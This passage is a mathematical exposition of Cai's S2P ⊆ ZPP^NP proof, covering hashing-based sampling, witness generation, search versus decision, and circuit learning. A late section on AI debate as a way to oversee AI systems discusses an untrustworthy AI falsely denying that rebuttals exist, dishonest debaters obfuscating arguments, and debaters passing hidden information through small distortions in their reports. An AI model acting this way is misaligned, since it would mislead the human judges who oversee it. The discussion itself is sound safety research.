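Flipping a coin at each bit where both values are still possible doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the survivors are 256-bit strings: the block of all 2^128 strings that begin with 128 ones, plus 128 strays, each made of fewer than 128 ones followed only by zeros. As long as the search has chosen only ones, both values are possible at each of the first 128 bits, and choosing a 0 leads to a stray. The search therefore reaches the block only if all 128 flips come up 1, which has probability 2^(−128), even though nearly every survivor is in the block.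 A sample drawn this way would almost certainly contain only strays, so a bad certificate that beats the strays and nothing else would beat the whole sample.

Cai's sampling lemma avoids both problems. Let E be the set to sample from, a set of n-bit strings with a fast membership test. For any given T containing more than half of E, the sample misses T with probability at most 2^(−2n). If E has at most n² members, the sample is all of E. For larger sets, the algorithm gives every string a random label, picks a label at random and uses the oracle to find a member of E with that label. If only one member has that label, the search order doesn't affect the result.

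### Universal hashing

The labels come from a *hash function*, which maps n-bit strings to k-bit strings. Two strings *collide* if they get the same label. The proof draws its hash functions from a small family that behaves randomly on any two strings at a time. A completely random function would be ideal, but writing one down takes a table with 2^n entries, which is too long to put into a SAT query.

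A family of hash functions is *2-universal* if, for any two different strings x and y and any two labels α and β, a randomly chosen function h from the family satisfies

Pr[h(x) = α and h(y) = β] = 2^(−2k).

Each string's label is therefore uniformly distributed, and the labels of two distinct strings are independent, so the strings collide with probability 2^(−k).

The standard example is h(x) = ax + b, where a and b are random elements of a finite field with 2^n elements. The elements of this field can be written as n-bit strings, which can be added, multiplied, and divided by anything except zero. For two different inputs x and y and any outputs u and v, the equations ax + b = u and ay + b = v have exactly one solution, a = (u − v)/(x − y) and b = u − ax, so every pair of outputs is equally likely.

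Arithmetic modulo 7 works the same way. The only function of this form that sends 2 to 3 and 5 to 4 is h(x) = 5x, with a = 5 and b = 0. There are 49 such functions and 49 possible pairs of outputs.

To get k-bit labels, we keep only the first k bits of ax + b. Each pair of k-bit labels extends to the same number of pairs of n-bit outputs, so the family stays 2-universal. The proof sometimes needs labels slightly longer than n bits, and the same formula works for these in a larger field. In both cases, the two field elements a and b describe the function, and a SAT query can include its computation.

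### Estimating the size of the set

The right number of labels depends on |E|. If there are too few, most members of E share a label with other members, and the order of the search matters again. If there are too many, almost every random label belongs to no member, and the procedure runs out of time. The procedure therefore has to estimate |E|, which is a form of approximate counting.

If a single function gave every member of E a different label, E could have no more members than there are labels. But a random function is unlikely to do this unless there are around |E|² labels, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. A function *isolates* a member of E if no other member gets the same label. Michael Sipser's method uses several functions and requires only that each member be isolated by at least one of them.

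**Isolation lemma.** Choose m functions independently from a 2-universal family with k-bit labels, where m ≥ k.

1. If |E| ≤ 2^(k−1), then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−k+1)), every member of E has some function among the m that isolates it.
2. If |E| > m · 2^k, this never happens.

Cai quotes the lemma without proof, but the proofs of both parts are short. For part 1, fix a member x of E. Under one random function, x collides with any given other member with probability 2^(−k). There are fewer than 2^(k−1) other members, so x collides with at least one of them with probability below 1/2. The probability that all m functions fail to isolate x is therefore below 2^(−m). By the union bound over at most 2^(k−1) members, the probability that some member has no function that isolates it is below 2^(k−1−m).

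For part 2, the members that one function isolates all have different labels, so there are at most 2^k of them. Together, m functions isolate at most m · 2^k members.

The oracle can check whether a particular choice of functions works. The functions fail if there is a string x in E and, for each function hᵢ, another string yᵢ in E with hᵢ(yᵢ) = hᵢ(x). These m + 1 strings are a certificate of polynomial length, so whether they exist is an NP question. If they don't exist, each member of E has at least one function that isolates it.

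The procedure uses m = 4n functions. For each k from 2 log n + 1 to n + 1, it draws 4n random functions with k-bit labels and asks the oracle whether they work. Let k₀ be the smallest k for which they do. By part 2 of the lemma,

|E| ≤ 4n · 2^(k₀).

Call this upper bound U. It holds with certainty, because the oracle has confirmed that these functions isolate everything.

The bound could still be far too large if all the smaller values of k failed through bad luck. To rule this out, let K be the whole number with 2^(K−1) < |E| ≤ 2^K. Part 1 applies at k = K + 1, where the functions work except with probability at most 2^(−(4n−K)), which is at most 2^(−3n). So almost certainly k₀ ≤ K + 1. Then 2^(k₀) ≤ 4 · 2^(K−1) < 4|E|, which gives U < 16n|E|. Together,

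U/(16n) < |E| ≤ U.

For example, if n = 256 and the set has exactly 2^128 strings, then K = 128. The procedure draws 4n = 1,024 = 2^10 functions for each k. For k ≤ 117, the oracle must report failure, because 1,024 functions with 117-bit labels can isolate at most 2^127 strings. At k = 129, the probability that the functions fail is at most 2^(−896). So k₀ almost certainly lies between 118 and 129.

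For completely random functions, a rough calculation gives k = 127 for the first success. Then U = 2^10 · 2^127 = 2^137, which is 512 times the true size. The value k₀ = 127 implies that |E| is more than 2^125 and at most 2^137. This estimate is crude, but it is narrower than the initial range of 2^16 to 2^256.

### Drawing labels at random

The procedure now draws new hash functions with labels of k₀ + 2 log n + 1 bits, which gives 2n² · 2^(k₀) = nU/2 possible labels. This is at least n/2 times the size of E, so most members of E should have a label that no other member shares.

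To make this precise, let C be the number of pairs in E that collide under one such function. There are fewer than |E|²/2 pairs, and each collides with probability 2/(nU), so the expected value of C is less than

|E|²/(nU) ≤ |E|/n.

By Markov's inequality, C is at least |E|/8 with probability at most 8/n. We call a function *good* if C is less than |E|/8. Each colliding pair involves two strings, so under a good function at most a quarter of the members of E collide, and at least three quarters have a label that no other member shares.

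If T contains more than half of E, then more than a quarter of E consists of members of T with unique labels, even if every colliding member is in T. This holds for every such T at once, but the random label chosen next may still not select a member of a particular T.

For each function, the procedure picks a label uniformly at random and asks the oracle whether any member of E has that label. If so, it finds such a member by self-reducibility and adds it to the sample. If not, it picks another label, and gives up on the function after 20n³ tries.

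Under a good function, at least 3|E|/4 labels belong to members of E. There are nU/2 labels in total, which is less than 8n²|E| by the lower bound on |E|. So each try succeeds with probability greater than 3/(32n²), and the probability that all 20n³ tries fail is below

(1 − 3/(32n²))^(20n³) < e^(−15n/8).

When a try succeeds, the label is uniformly distributed over the labels carried by members of E. There are at most |E| such labels, and more than |E|/4 of them are each carried by exactly one member of E, which lies in T. The recovered string is therefore in T with probability at least 1/4. When several members share a label, the order of the search may favor members outside T, but this does not affect the bound, which counts only labels carried by one member.

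In the example with 2^128 strings and U = 2^137, the labels have 127 + 16 + 1 = 144 bits. A random label belongs to some member with probability about 1 in 65,536. The procedure makes up to 20 · 256³ (about 336 million) tries per function, so under a good function it should find a member long before reaching that limit. Overestimating |E| makes the search longer because the members are spread more thinly over the labels, but it also makes collisions rarer. An underestimate would cause more collisions and could bring back the bias, but the isolation test rules that out.

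### Adding up the errors

One function yields a member of T with probability of only about 1/4, and the function may not be good in the first place. Cai therefore draws n functions, takes one string from each function that yields any, and repeats this with new functions 5n times. The probability that none of n independent functions is good is at most (8/n)^n. The procedure can't identify the good functions, so it keeps every string it finds. Strings from the other functions are harmless because they also belong to E.

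The procedure can miss T in four ways. The table gives the bound for each and its value for 256-bit strings:

| What goes wrong | Bound | For n = 256, about |
|---|---|---|
| The size estimate fails or is too large | 2^(−3n) | 2^(−768) |
| In some repetition, none of the n functions is good | 5n · (8/n)^n | 2^(−1270) |
| In some repetition, a good function yields no string | 5n · e^(−15n/8) | 2^(−682) |
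| The strings from good functions all lie outside T | (3/4)^(5n) | 2^(−531) |

For n = 256, the sum is far below the lemma's bound of 2^(−512). The last term dominates for large n, and (3/4)^5 is about 0.237, slightly less than 1/4, so 5n repetitions are enough but 4n would not be.

The bound 2^(−2n) holds only for n ≥ 64, where n is a power of 2. At n = 32, the second term alone is 160 · (1/4)^32, which is larger than 2^(−64). This doesn't affect the theorem, because one can pad shorter certificates to 64 bits.

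The sample contains at most 5n² strings. For n = 256, that is 327,680, whereas 512 would be enough if uniform draws were available. The procedure may try up to 100n⁵ labels to find them. Both bounds are polynomial, which is enough for the theorem, but they could be much smaller. For example, one new function per repetition would be enough if the number of repetitions rose from 5n to 6n. For n ≥ 64, each function is good with probability at least 7/8, and a good function yields a member of T with probability almost 1/4, so each repetition misses with probability about 0.78. The probability that all 6n repetitions miss is below 2^(−2n), and the sample has at most 6n strings.

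### Sampling from a set that changes every round

The lemma is about a fixed set S that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise. The loop applies it to the surviving set Z(Y), which depends on the input x and changes whenever the algorithm adds a certificate to Y, so the lemma as stated doesn't cover this case.

The sampling proof still works when the membership test for S contains constants such as x and the certificates in Y, because it uses S only through that test. The algorithm queries the oracle for members of S that collide, have a given label, or have given values in their first few bits. Each query contains a copy of the membership test. Y never has more than n + 1 certificates, so the queries stay polynomial in size. The error bounds depend only on n and hold for every set of n-bit strings.

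Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) explicitly address a similar problem in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*. They study how to draw random NP certificates, or *witnesses*, for a given input. Here the input would be the pair (x, Y), and the witnesses would be the strings z that beat every y in Y. One fixed polynomial-time test then covers all rounds, and only its input changes. Bellare et al. also define a *universal generator*, which receives a description of the test as an input, and remark that all known constructions extend to this form.

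### Generating witnesses uniformly

Cai notes that earlier work could have supplied the samples. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, showed how to draw witnesses uniformly, up to an exponentially small error, in randomized polynomial time with an NP oracle. To draw them exactly uniformly, they needed a Σ2 oracle, which is more powerful.

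Their method corrects the biased coin flips from the start of this section. It still chooses the string one bit at a time, but it weights each coin by the number of witnesses with each value of the next bit. If three quarters of the remaining witnesses have a 1 in the next position, the coin comes up 1 with probability 3/4. If the counts are exact, the probabilities of the successive bits multiply to 1/|E| for every witness. In the example with the strays, the first coin would come up 0 with probability 1/(2^128 + 128), which is the correct probability for a single stray.

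Exact counts are out of reach for an NP oracle, so the method uses approximate ones. Each count must be accurate to within a factor of about 1 + 1/n, because small errors could accumulate over n bits (Delannoy and Meel, 2022, *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*). The method calls the counting routine about 2n times.

Bellare and colleagues showed how to draw a witness exactly uniformly with only an NP oracle. They also use hashing, but with fewer labels than witnesses, so that about n² witnesses share each label and form a *cell*. The oracle checks that every cell has fewer than 2n² members, which is possible because 2n² different witnesses with the same label would certify that a cell is too large. The procedure picks a random cell and lists all its members. It then draws a random number j between 1 and 2n² and outputs the jth member, or reports failure if the cell has fewer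 than j members.

With 2^128 witnesses of 256 bits, a typical run would use 2^112 cells, which have 2^16 witnesses each on average. The procedure picks any particular cell with probability 2^(−112) and then any particular member of it with probability 2^(−17). Each witness therefore comes out with probability exactly 2^(−129), however many witnesses share its cell, so the procedure outputs some witness half the time. On any input, the procedure provably succeeds with probability at least 0.2. Each attempt then yields a member of a given majority T with probability above 0.1, so 14n attempts would satisfy Cai's lemma.

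Bellare and colleagues remove the bias by listing the whole cell, so the order in which the oracle finds its members doesn't matter. Cai instead uses so many labels that most cells contain at most one member. The exact method of Bellare and colleagues needs stronger hash functions, because its analysis has to control every cell at once, and there may be nearly 2^n cells. It uses random polynomials of degree n − 1, whose labels are independent for any n strings. Cai only needs most members to avoid collisions, which follows from a bound on the average number of colliding pairs. For that bound, Cai can use the linear function ax + b, whose labels are independent for any two strings.

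Delannoy and Meel later combined features of both earlier methods. Their algorithm estimates the number of solutions once, hashes them into cells and inspects only the cell it has picked. It needs hash functions whose labels are independent for any three strings. With a SAT solver in place of the oracle, it produced samples for all 562 test formulas within an hour each. The 1986 method timed out on 544 of them and the exactly uniform method on all 562. Their algorithm outputs each solution with probability within a factor of 1 + ε of uniform, for any ε > 0 chosen in advance. Even ε = 1 would be enough for the sampling lemma, since each draw would still hit a given majority with probability above 1/4.

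Cai gives two reasons for proving a separate lemma. The lemma has a simple, self-contained proof and is sufficient for the theorem. It also avoids an appearance of circularity in his claim about the Karp–Lipton theorem, which describes what follows if NP has small circuits. The previous strongest version of that theorem, by Bshouty and colleagues and by Köbler and Watanabe, had a more involved proof that relied on the work of Jerrum and colleagues, among others. Cai wanted to show that the short textbook argument now gave a stronger version, which would have been less convincing if the comparison had depended on the longer proofs. He adds that the choice of proof for the lemma makes no logical difference.

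Some related theorems now have simpler hashing proofs. Volkovich (2026), in *Yet Another Proof that BPP ⊆ PH*, adapts the cells of Bellare and colleagues to distinguish a set containing at least three quarters of all n-bit strings from one containing at most a quarter. The larger set has so many strings that every hash function produces a crowded cell. For the smaller set, a random hash function almost certainly leaves every cell below the threshold. One NP query can check for a crowded cell, which gives short proofs that BPP and MA lie in ZPP^NP. The test doesn't replace the sampling lemma, because both sets it compares may contain a constant fraction of all strings, while the surviving set in Cai's loop shrinks towards the empty set.

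## Deciding who is right versus finding an unbeatable argument

Cai's algorithm determines which prover is right, usually without finding that prover's irrefutable certificate. The loop can end with an answer in four ways, and the algorithm has an irrefutable certificate only when it rejects in step 3. Cai notes that in both accepting cases, the algorithm has established that x is in the language but may not have found the y that the definition promises.

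The algorithm can always produce a *collectively irrefutable set*, a short list of certificates from one side such that every opposing certificate loses to at least one of them.

### The list behind each answer

| How the run ends | Collectively irrefutable set | Maximum size | For n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts in step 2 | the list Y | n | 256 |
| Accepts in step 3 | Y, plus a y that beats z for each listed survivor z | n² + n | 65,792 |
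| Rejects in step 3 | one z that no y beats | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects in step 4 | the sample Z′ | 5n² | 327,680 |

Only the second row takes extra work. When the algorithm accepts in step 3, the oracle has confirmed that each listed survivor loses to some y, and self-reducibility finds such a y. Every other column already loses to a member of Y. If x ∈ L, one extra certificate is enough, because the irrefutable y₀ beats all the listed survivors, so the oracle can find a single y that does. The list {15, 0} in the 16-by-16 example was a set of this kind.

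One NP query checks any such list, and under the promise a valid list shows which side is right. Chakaravarthy and Roy note that a collectively irrefutable set of rows is therefore as useful as a single irrefutable row for proving that x is in the language.

### Lists in which most members win

The list is less useful to a prover, who has to submit a single certificate. Picking a member at random is risky because an opponent might lose to only one of the 256.

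Cai (2007), the journal version of the paper, gives a method for finding a stronger list, in which at least half of the members beat any given opponent. Chakaravarthy and Roy describe the method in *Arthur and Merlin as Oracles* and extend it from one half to any fraction α below 1.

Suppose the algorithm has established that x ∈ L. It then builds a new list of rows one at a time, sorting the columns into classes by how many listed rows beat them. For a target of one half, each new row must beat at least three quarters of *every* class. If it only had to beat three quarters of all columns, the rows might all fail to beat the same quarter. A suitable row exists because y₀ beats every column, and the algorithm can find one by sampling from each class and asking the oracle for a row that beats all the samples.

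A weighted count shows that this works. Give each column the weight 3^(−d), where d is the number of listed rows that beat it. The total weight starts at 2^n. A new row cuts the weight of every column it beats to a third, so each class keeps at most

1/4 + (3/4) · (1/3) = 1/2

of its weight. After t rows, the total is at most 2^(n−t). But a column that loses to no more than half of the list weighs at least 3^(−t/2), which is more than the total once t exceeds about 4.82n. From then on there can be no such column. With 256-bit certificates, 1,234 rows are enough.

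For a general α, Chakaravarthy and Roy require each new row to beat a fraction (1 + α)/2 of every class, and they use 2(n + 1)(1 + α)/(1 − α) rows. For α = 0.99 and n = 256, this is 102,286 rows. A prover who submits a random row from this list has at least a 99% chance of beating any opponent who doesn't know which row was drawn, so drawing at random is a near-optimal strategy in the game that the matrix defines.

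### Why fixing one bit at a time fails

For NP problems, self-reducibility turns a method for deciding into a method for finding a solution. The same approach is not guaranteed to work with Cai's algorithm. It would run the algorithm on only the rows that start with 1, then on the rows that start with 0 if the algorithm rejects, but half of a matrix may violate the promise even if the whole matrix satisfies it.

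The search can go wrong, as in the 16-by-16 example, where the only irrefutable row is row 2, or 0010 in binary. Among the rows that start with 1, rows 8 to 14 each beat the four columns whose numbers have the same remainder modulo 4 as the row's, and row 15 beats columns 12 to 15. None of these rows is irrefutable, but together they beat every column, so the algorithm accepts and the search fixes the first bit as 1.

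The search then tries rows 12 to 15. All four lose to column 3, so the algorithm rejects and the search turns to rows 8 to 11. Together these beat every column, and the algorithm accepts again. The search next tries rows 10 and 11, which both lose to column 0, and then rows 8 and 9, which both lose to column 2. The algorithm rejects both pairs, so the search fails without ever considering row 2.

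Chakaravarthy and Roy give evidence that cleverer methods would fail too. Suppose a ZPP^NP algorithm could take a small circuit for any matrix that has an irrefutable certificate and find one. Now take any language in Σ2, write the values of its predicate R(x, y, z) into a matrix and run the supposed algorithm on it:

- If x ∈ L, the matrix has an all-ones row, so the algorithm very probably returns one.
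- If x ∉ L, there is no all-ones row. There may be no all-zeros column either, in which case the algorithm may return anything.

A single NP query checks whether the returned string is an all-ones row, so this procedure never accepts wrongly. Every language in Σ2 would then have a fast randomized algorithm with an NP oracle, and by known results the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to BPP^NP. Most theorists expect the hierarchy to have infinitely many levels, so such an algorithm would greatly surprise them.

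### Fortnow's theorem on search

The hypothetical algorithm in this argument must handle every matrix that contains an irrefutable certificate, even if the same predicate R violates the promise on other inputs. A verifier for an S2P language must satisfy the promise on *every* input, so finding its irrefutable certificates might be easier. Fortnow determined how hard this search problem is in December 2025.

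A *search problem* asks for a string w that stands in a given relation to the input x. It is *total* if every input has at least one solution. TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions have polynomial length and can be checked quickly. Factoring is an example, since every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization and multiplication is fast. TFNP^NP is defined the same way, except that the check can use an NP oracle. It includes finding a largest clique in a network. Every network has one, and a single query about whether the network has a clique of size k + 1 shows whether a clique of size k is the largest.

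**Theorem (Fortnow).** Finding irrefutable certificates for S2P is equivalent to TFNP^NP.

Equivalence means that a fast algorithm can translate any problem of either kind into one of the other kind, and translate the solutions back.

The search problem for an S2P verifier is to find an irrefutable certificate and say which side it belongs to. Solving it decides who is right, because by definition only the correct side has such a certificate. The promise makes this problem total, and one NP query checks a solution by testing whether any opposing certificate beats it.

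For the other direction, take any problem in TFNP^NP. Let A be the deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that uses a SAT oracle to check whether w solves x. We build a game about transcripts of A:

1. The yes-prover submits a proposed solution w, the oracle's answers during the run of A on (x, w), and a satisfying assignment for each formula with the answer "yes".
2. The no-prover submits the number of one query and an assignment for its variables.
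3. The verifier replays A, using the submitted answers in place of the oracle. It rejects if A does not accept w, if one of the yes-prover's assignments fails, or if the no-prover's assignment satisfies a formula that the transcript marks "no". Otherwise it accepts.

The problem is total, so every x has a correct solution w. If the yes-prover submits w with the true oracle answers, the verifier accepts whatever the no-prover sends. The yes-prover therefore has an irrefutable certificate on every input, and the game satisfies the promise.

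Conversely, suppose some y is irrefutable. Its "yes" answers are correct because the assignments prove them. Its "no" answers are correct because a satisfying assignment for any of those formulas would have let the no-prover refute y. So the verifier has replayed the true run of A. That run accepted w, so w solves x, and we can read w from y.

In the clique example, the yes-prover submits a clique and claims that no larger one exists, and the no-prover wins by presenting a larger one. The irrefutable certificates are exactly the largest cliques.

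This game defines a language that contains every string, so deciding the language is trivial, but the game's search problem can be as hard as any in TFNP^NP.

For a language in Σ2 ∩ Π2, every "yes" instance x has a witness u such that R₁(x, u, v) = 1 for all v, and every "no" instance has a witness that passes a similar test with a second predicate R₂. The problem of finding either kind of witness is total, because x is either in the language or not, and one NP query checks a solution. The problem is therefore in TFNP^NP, and by Fortnow's theorem it reduces to finding an irrefutable certificate.

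Now suppose that search reduces to decision for S2P, meaning that a fast algorithm could find irrefutable certificates by asking membership questions about S2P languages. Cai's algorithm can answer those questions in ZPP^NP, so the whole search would run in ZPP^NP. It would find a witness for any input to any language in Σ2 ∩ Π2, and the witness reveals the answer. Hence:

**Corollary.** If search reduces to decision for S2P, then Σ2 ∩ Π2 ⊆ ZPP^NP.

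This is weaker than a collapse of the hierarchy, but it would still be striking, since nobody knows how to extend Cai's theorem from S2P to all of Σ2 ∩ Π2. Neither this corollary nor the result of Chakaravarthy and Roy proves that the search is hard. If P equals NP, irrefutable certificates are easy to find.

### When neither side has an irrefutable certificate

The analysis of the loop's speed does not depend on the promise, so Cai's algorithm almost always gives an answer, even when every certificate on both sides has a rebuttal. The table above also still describes the list the algorithm can produce. Without the promise, though, an acceptance in step 3 may require a separate y for each survivor.

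Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson had proved that every matrix with n-bit certificates has a collectively irrefutable set of n rows or n columns. Chakaravarthy and Roy used this result in an algorithm that finds such a set with at most n² members. The algorithm applies their method for matrices with an irrefutable certificate to an enlarged matrix, in which each row represents a list of n original rows and wins if any of them does. It also applies the method to a similar matrix for columns.

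Without the promise, as the altered four-by-four matrix showed, "accept" establishes only that the yes-prover would win if it could read the no-prover's argument first, and "reject" only that the no-prover would win if it could read the yes-prover's argument first.

If the algorithm and its mirror image give different answers, as they did on that matrix, neither side has an irrefutable certificate. If they give the same answer, the side they favor may still lack one. For example, when each row beats only the column with the same number, both runs reject even though no column beats every row. Starting from row 0, Cai's loop draws a sample with at least two different columns, finds no row that beats them all, and rejects. Starting from column 0, the mirror image finds that only row 0 survives and that column 1 beats it, so it rejects too.

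### A debate judge with perfect search

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue against each other, and a human decides who has won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in 2018. In their complexity-theoretic model, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both sides play optimally over polynomially many turns, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

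Suppose two debaters each submit one argument at the same time, and the side that is right always has an unbeatable argument, meaning one that withstands every reply. This is the S2P model. Cai's theorem then implies that a judge who could flip coins and had perfect NP search could reach the correct verdict without reading either submission, though this is an inference from the theorem and not a result from the debate literature. The judge could also write down a list of arguments that together answer every possible reply, and anyone with NP search could check the list with one query. But nobody knows how such a judge could find a single unbeatable argument.

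When both debaters are all-powerful, secrecy limits only the side that is wrong. But a debater who has only the list of 102,286 arguments needs to hide which one it randomly chose even when it is right, because an opponent who sees the choice can find a rebuttal, if one exists, with a single search.

All of this depends on strong idealisations, including a perfect oracle. When a search succeeds, the judge can check what it found, but a report that nothing exists comes with no evidence. Each of the algorithm's four ways of answering relies on at least one such report. If an untrustworthy AI system did the searching, it could deny that any no-prover argument beats the list Y, and the judge would wrongly accept. An opposing debater could prevent this by producing the missing argument, which is a reason to keep opponents in the process.

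The algorithm also needs the verdict rule as an exact program, because each SAT query contains a copy of the verifier. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) treat human judgment as a black box that an algorithm can query but not inspect. Some classical results on interactive proofs get their strength from inspecting the computation inside the box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over to people, since one would essentially have to "read the code" behind a human judgment. Cai's algorithm would also need that code to work with a human judge.

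A model trained to predict the judge's verdicts would supply a program, but "zero error" would then mean only that the answer agrees with the model. The algorithm searches through all possible arguments, including any meaningless strings that the model happens to rate as convincing. If the wrong side has a string that beats every opposing argument according to the model, the algorithm will reliably give the wrong answer.

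The remaining idealisation is that the right side always has an unbeatable argument. On a question with real evidence on both sides, every short argument might have a good reply. The judge would still reach a verdict, but it might be different if the loop collected the other side's arguments instead.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Newer debate theory drops the assumption that debaters are all-powerful. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats a debate as a zero-sum game and gives protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even when restricted to strategies that run within a fixed time. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge.

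Recursive debate avoids this by having one debater divide a claim into subclaims and the other choose which to dispute. But it runs into the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't locate the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In Cai's setting, by contrast, an NP oracle can find a rebuttal to any given argument in one search, if one exists, and the hard part is finding an argument that has no rebuttal.

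Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but the second, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, the prover cannot reliably fault the estimates, and the estimator wins. On average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

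The method limits honest provers to *stable* arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. A correct argument that depends delicately on many uncertain steps will lose. The estimator's winning strategy may also depend on the prover's strategy, so the guarantee assumes that the prover commits first.

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In their example, a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. The first debater, Alice, says that 66 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and catch an error with probability above 1/4. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim,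 a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this sensitive to error.

In general, a number ρ measures an argument's sensitivity, and Bob's random choice finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is about 4. If subclaims are divided the same way through d levels, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1/1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to expose a false claim with probability 99%. The full tree would have 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims at the bottom.

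Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can only query human judgment as a black box can't do much better. It needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw with constant probability, even when an honest Bob helps the judge. This lower bound doesn't apply to Cai's algorithm, which has the verifier's code.

These results concern whether the verdict is correct, but a debater may have several winning arguments to choose from. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how a debater can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question. In the paper's protocol, the debater reports probabilities and can distort them slightly without affecting who wins, but the information these distortions reveal can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the S2P model, the side that is right has a similar choice whenever it has more than one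 irrefutable certificate. A judge who ran Cai's algorithm would take no arguments from the debaters, so the algorithm's coin flips and search order would determine which arguments appeared on the list.

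## The same result from circuit learning and from zero-sum games

Two other algorithms, like Cai's loop, use an NP oracle to sample from an exponentially large set of candidates and look for a string that defeats many of them at once. The older one learns an unknown circuit from its wrong guesses. The newer one finds good strategies for very large zero-sum games and gives a second proof of Cai's theorem.

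### Learning a circuit from counterexamples

In Dana Angluin's model of *exact learning*, a learner tries to identify an unknown function f on n-bit inputs, knowing only that some circuit with at most s gates computes it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a circuit g and asks whether g computes f. The answer is either "yes" or a *counterexample*, an input a with g(a) ≠ f(a). The learner can't choose the counterexample, so it has to make progress even with the least helpful one.

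Nick Littlestone's *Halving algorithm* guarantees this. The candidates are all circuits with at most s gates that give the right output on every counterexample so far, and the learner proposes their majority vote. The majority is wrong on each new counterexample, so each one eliminates at least half of the candidates. A correct circuit is never eliminated, so the number of counterexamples is at most the base-2 logarithm of the initial number of candidates.

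Suppose the circuits have 100 inputs and 1,000 gates. Two bits can record a gate's type, and 11 bits can record each of its two input wires, since there are 1,100 wires. A circuit then takes 24,000 bits to describe, so there are at most 2^24,000 candidates and the learner receives at most 24,000 counterexamples.

A majority vote of 2^24,000 circuits is too large to write down. Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues (1996), in *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, instead propose the majority vote of a small random sample of candidates. Running a circuit on the counterexamples collected so far is a fast test of whether it is a candidate, so the learner can draw the sample with an NP oracle, using the method of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani.

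The sampled majority is good enough because any counterexample to it very likely removes at least a quarter of the candidates. Take an input a on which more than three quarters of the candidates are right, and draw 12n candidates at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, the probability that at least half of the sample is wrong on a is below e^(−1.5n), or about 2^(−2.16n). There are only 2^n inputs, so the probability that this happens on at least one such input is below 2^(−n). If it happens on none of them, the sampled majority is wrong only on inputs where at least a quarter of all candidates are wrong. In the example, the learner would sample 1,200 circuits at a time and see at most about 57,800 counterexamples, as long as this holds for every sample.

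In exchange, the learner outputs a larger circuit. Tamon gives its size as O(sn + n log n), roughly n times the size of the circuit the learner is looking for. The output is always correct because the learner stops only when an equivalence query returns "yes".

Cai's loop has the same structure, with surviving no-prover certificates as the candidates and y\* as the counterexample. Both proofs take a union bound over the possible counterexamples, which are inputs for the learner and bad certificates for Cai's loop. But if x ∈ L, some y beats every certificate in Cai's sample. A learner can't expect an input on which every sampled circuit fails, so it has to rely on a majority of them, and it removes a quarter of the candidates where Cai's loop removes half.

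*Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* (Aaronson, 2005) describes a version that leaves the majority vote until the end. Each round uses the oracle to search for an input on which at least a third of the remaining candidates fail, and uses hashing to express "at least a third" in an NP query. When no such input is left, a random remaining candidate is right on any given input with probability at least 2/3, so the majority vote of one polynomial-size sample computes f.

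Each query in this algorithm depends on the answers to earlier ones. Aaronson showed that no *relativizing* technique can let the learner submit all its NP queries at once. A technique relativizes if it still works when all machines and circuits get access to the same additional oracle.

### Finding circuits for SAT

For some functions, the NP oracle can answer the equivalence queries. If f is given by a circuit C, for example, then whether g and C differ on some input is an NP question. The learning algorithm can therefore take any circuit and find an equivalent one whose size, as Aaronson notes, is within a factor of O(n/log n) of the smallest possible.

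Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe applied the algorithm to SAT, assuming that SAT has polynomial-size circuits. If a proposed circuit rejects a satisfiable formula, a satisfying assignment proves the mistake, so the oracle can find such a formula. There may be no short proof of the mistake when the circuit accepts an unsatisfiable formula.

Self-reducibility removes mistakes of the second kind. It turns a circuit for SAT into a somewhat larger *search circuit*, which looks for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. If we answer "satisfiable" only when the assignment it outputs works, all remaining mistakes are of the first kind, and a single NP query determines whether there are any. The learner no longer needs a teacher, and the whole computation runs in ZPP^NP. Whenever SAT has small circuits, this algorithm finds some. Bshouty and colleagues had already pointed out that the polynomial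 hierarchy would then collapse to ZPP^NP.

When the candidates are search circuits, the learner doesn't need the majority vote either. It can run every sampled circuit and answer "satisfiable" if any finds a satisfying assignment. A counterexample is then a satisfiable formula on which *all* the sampled circuits fail, which is the same condition that Cai's loop places on y\*.

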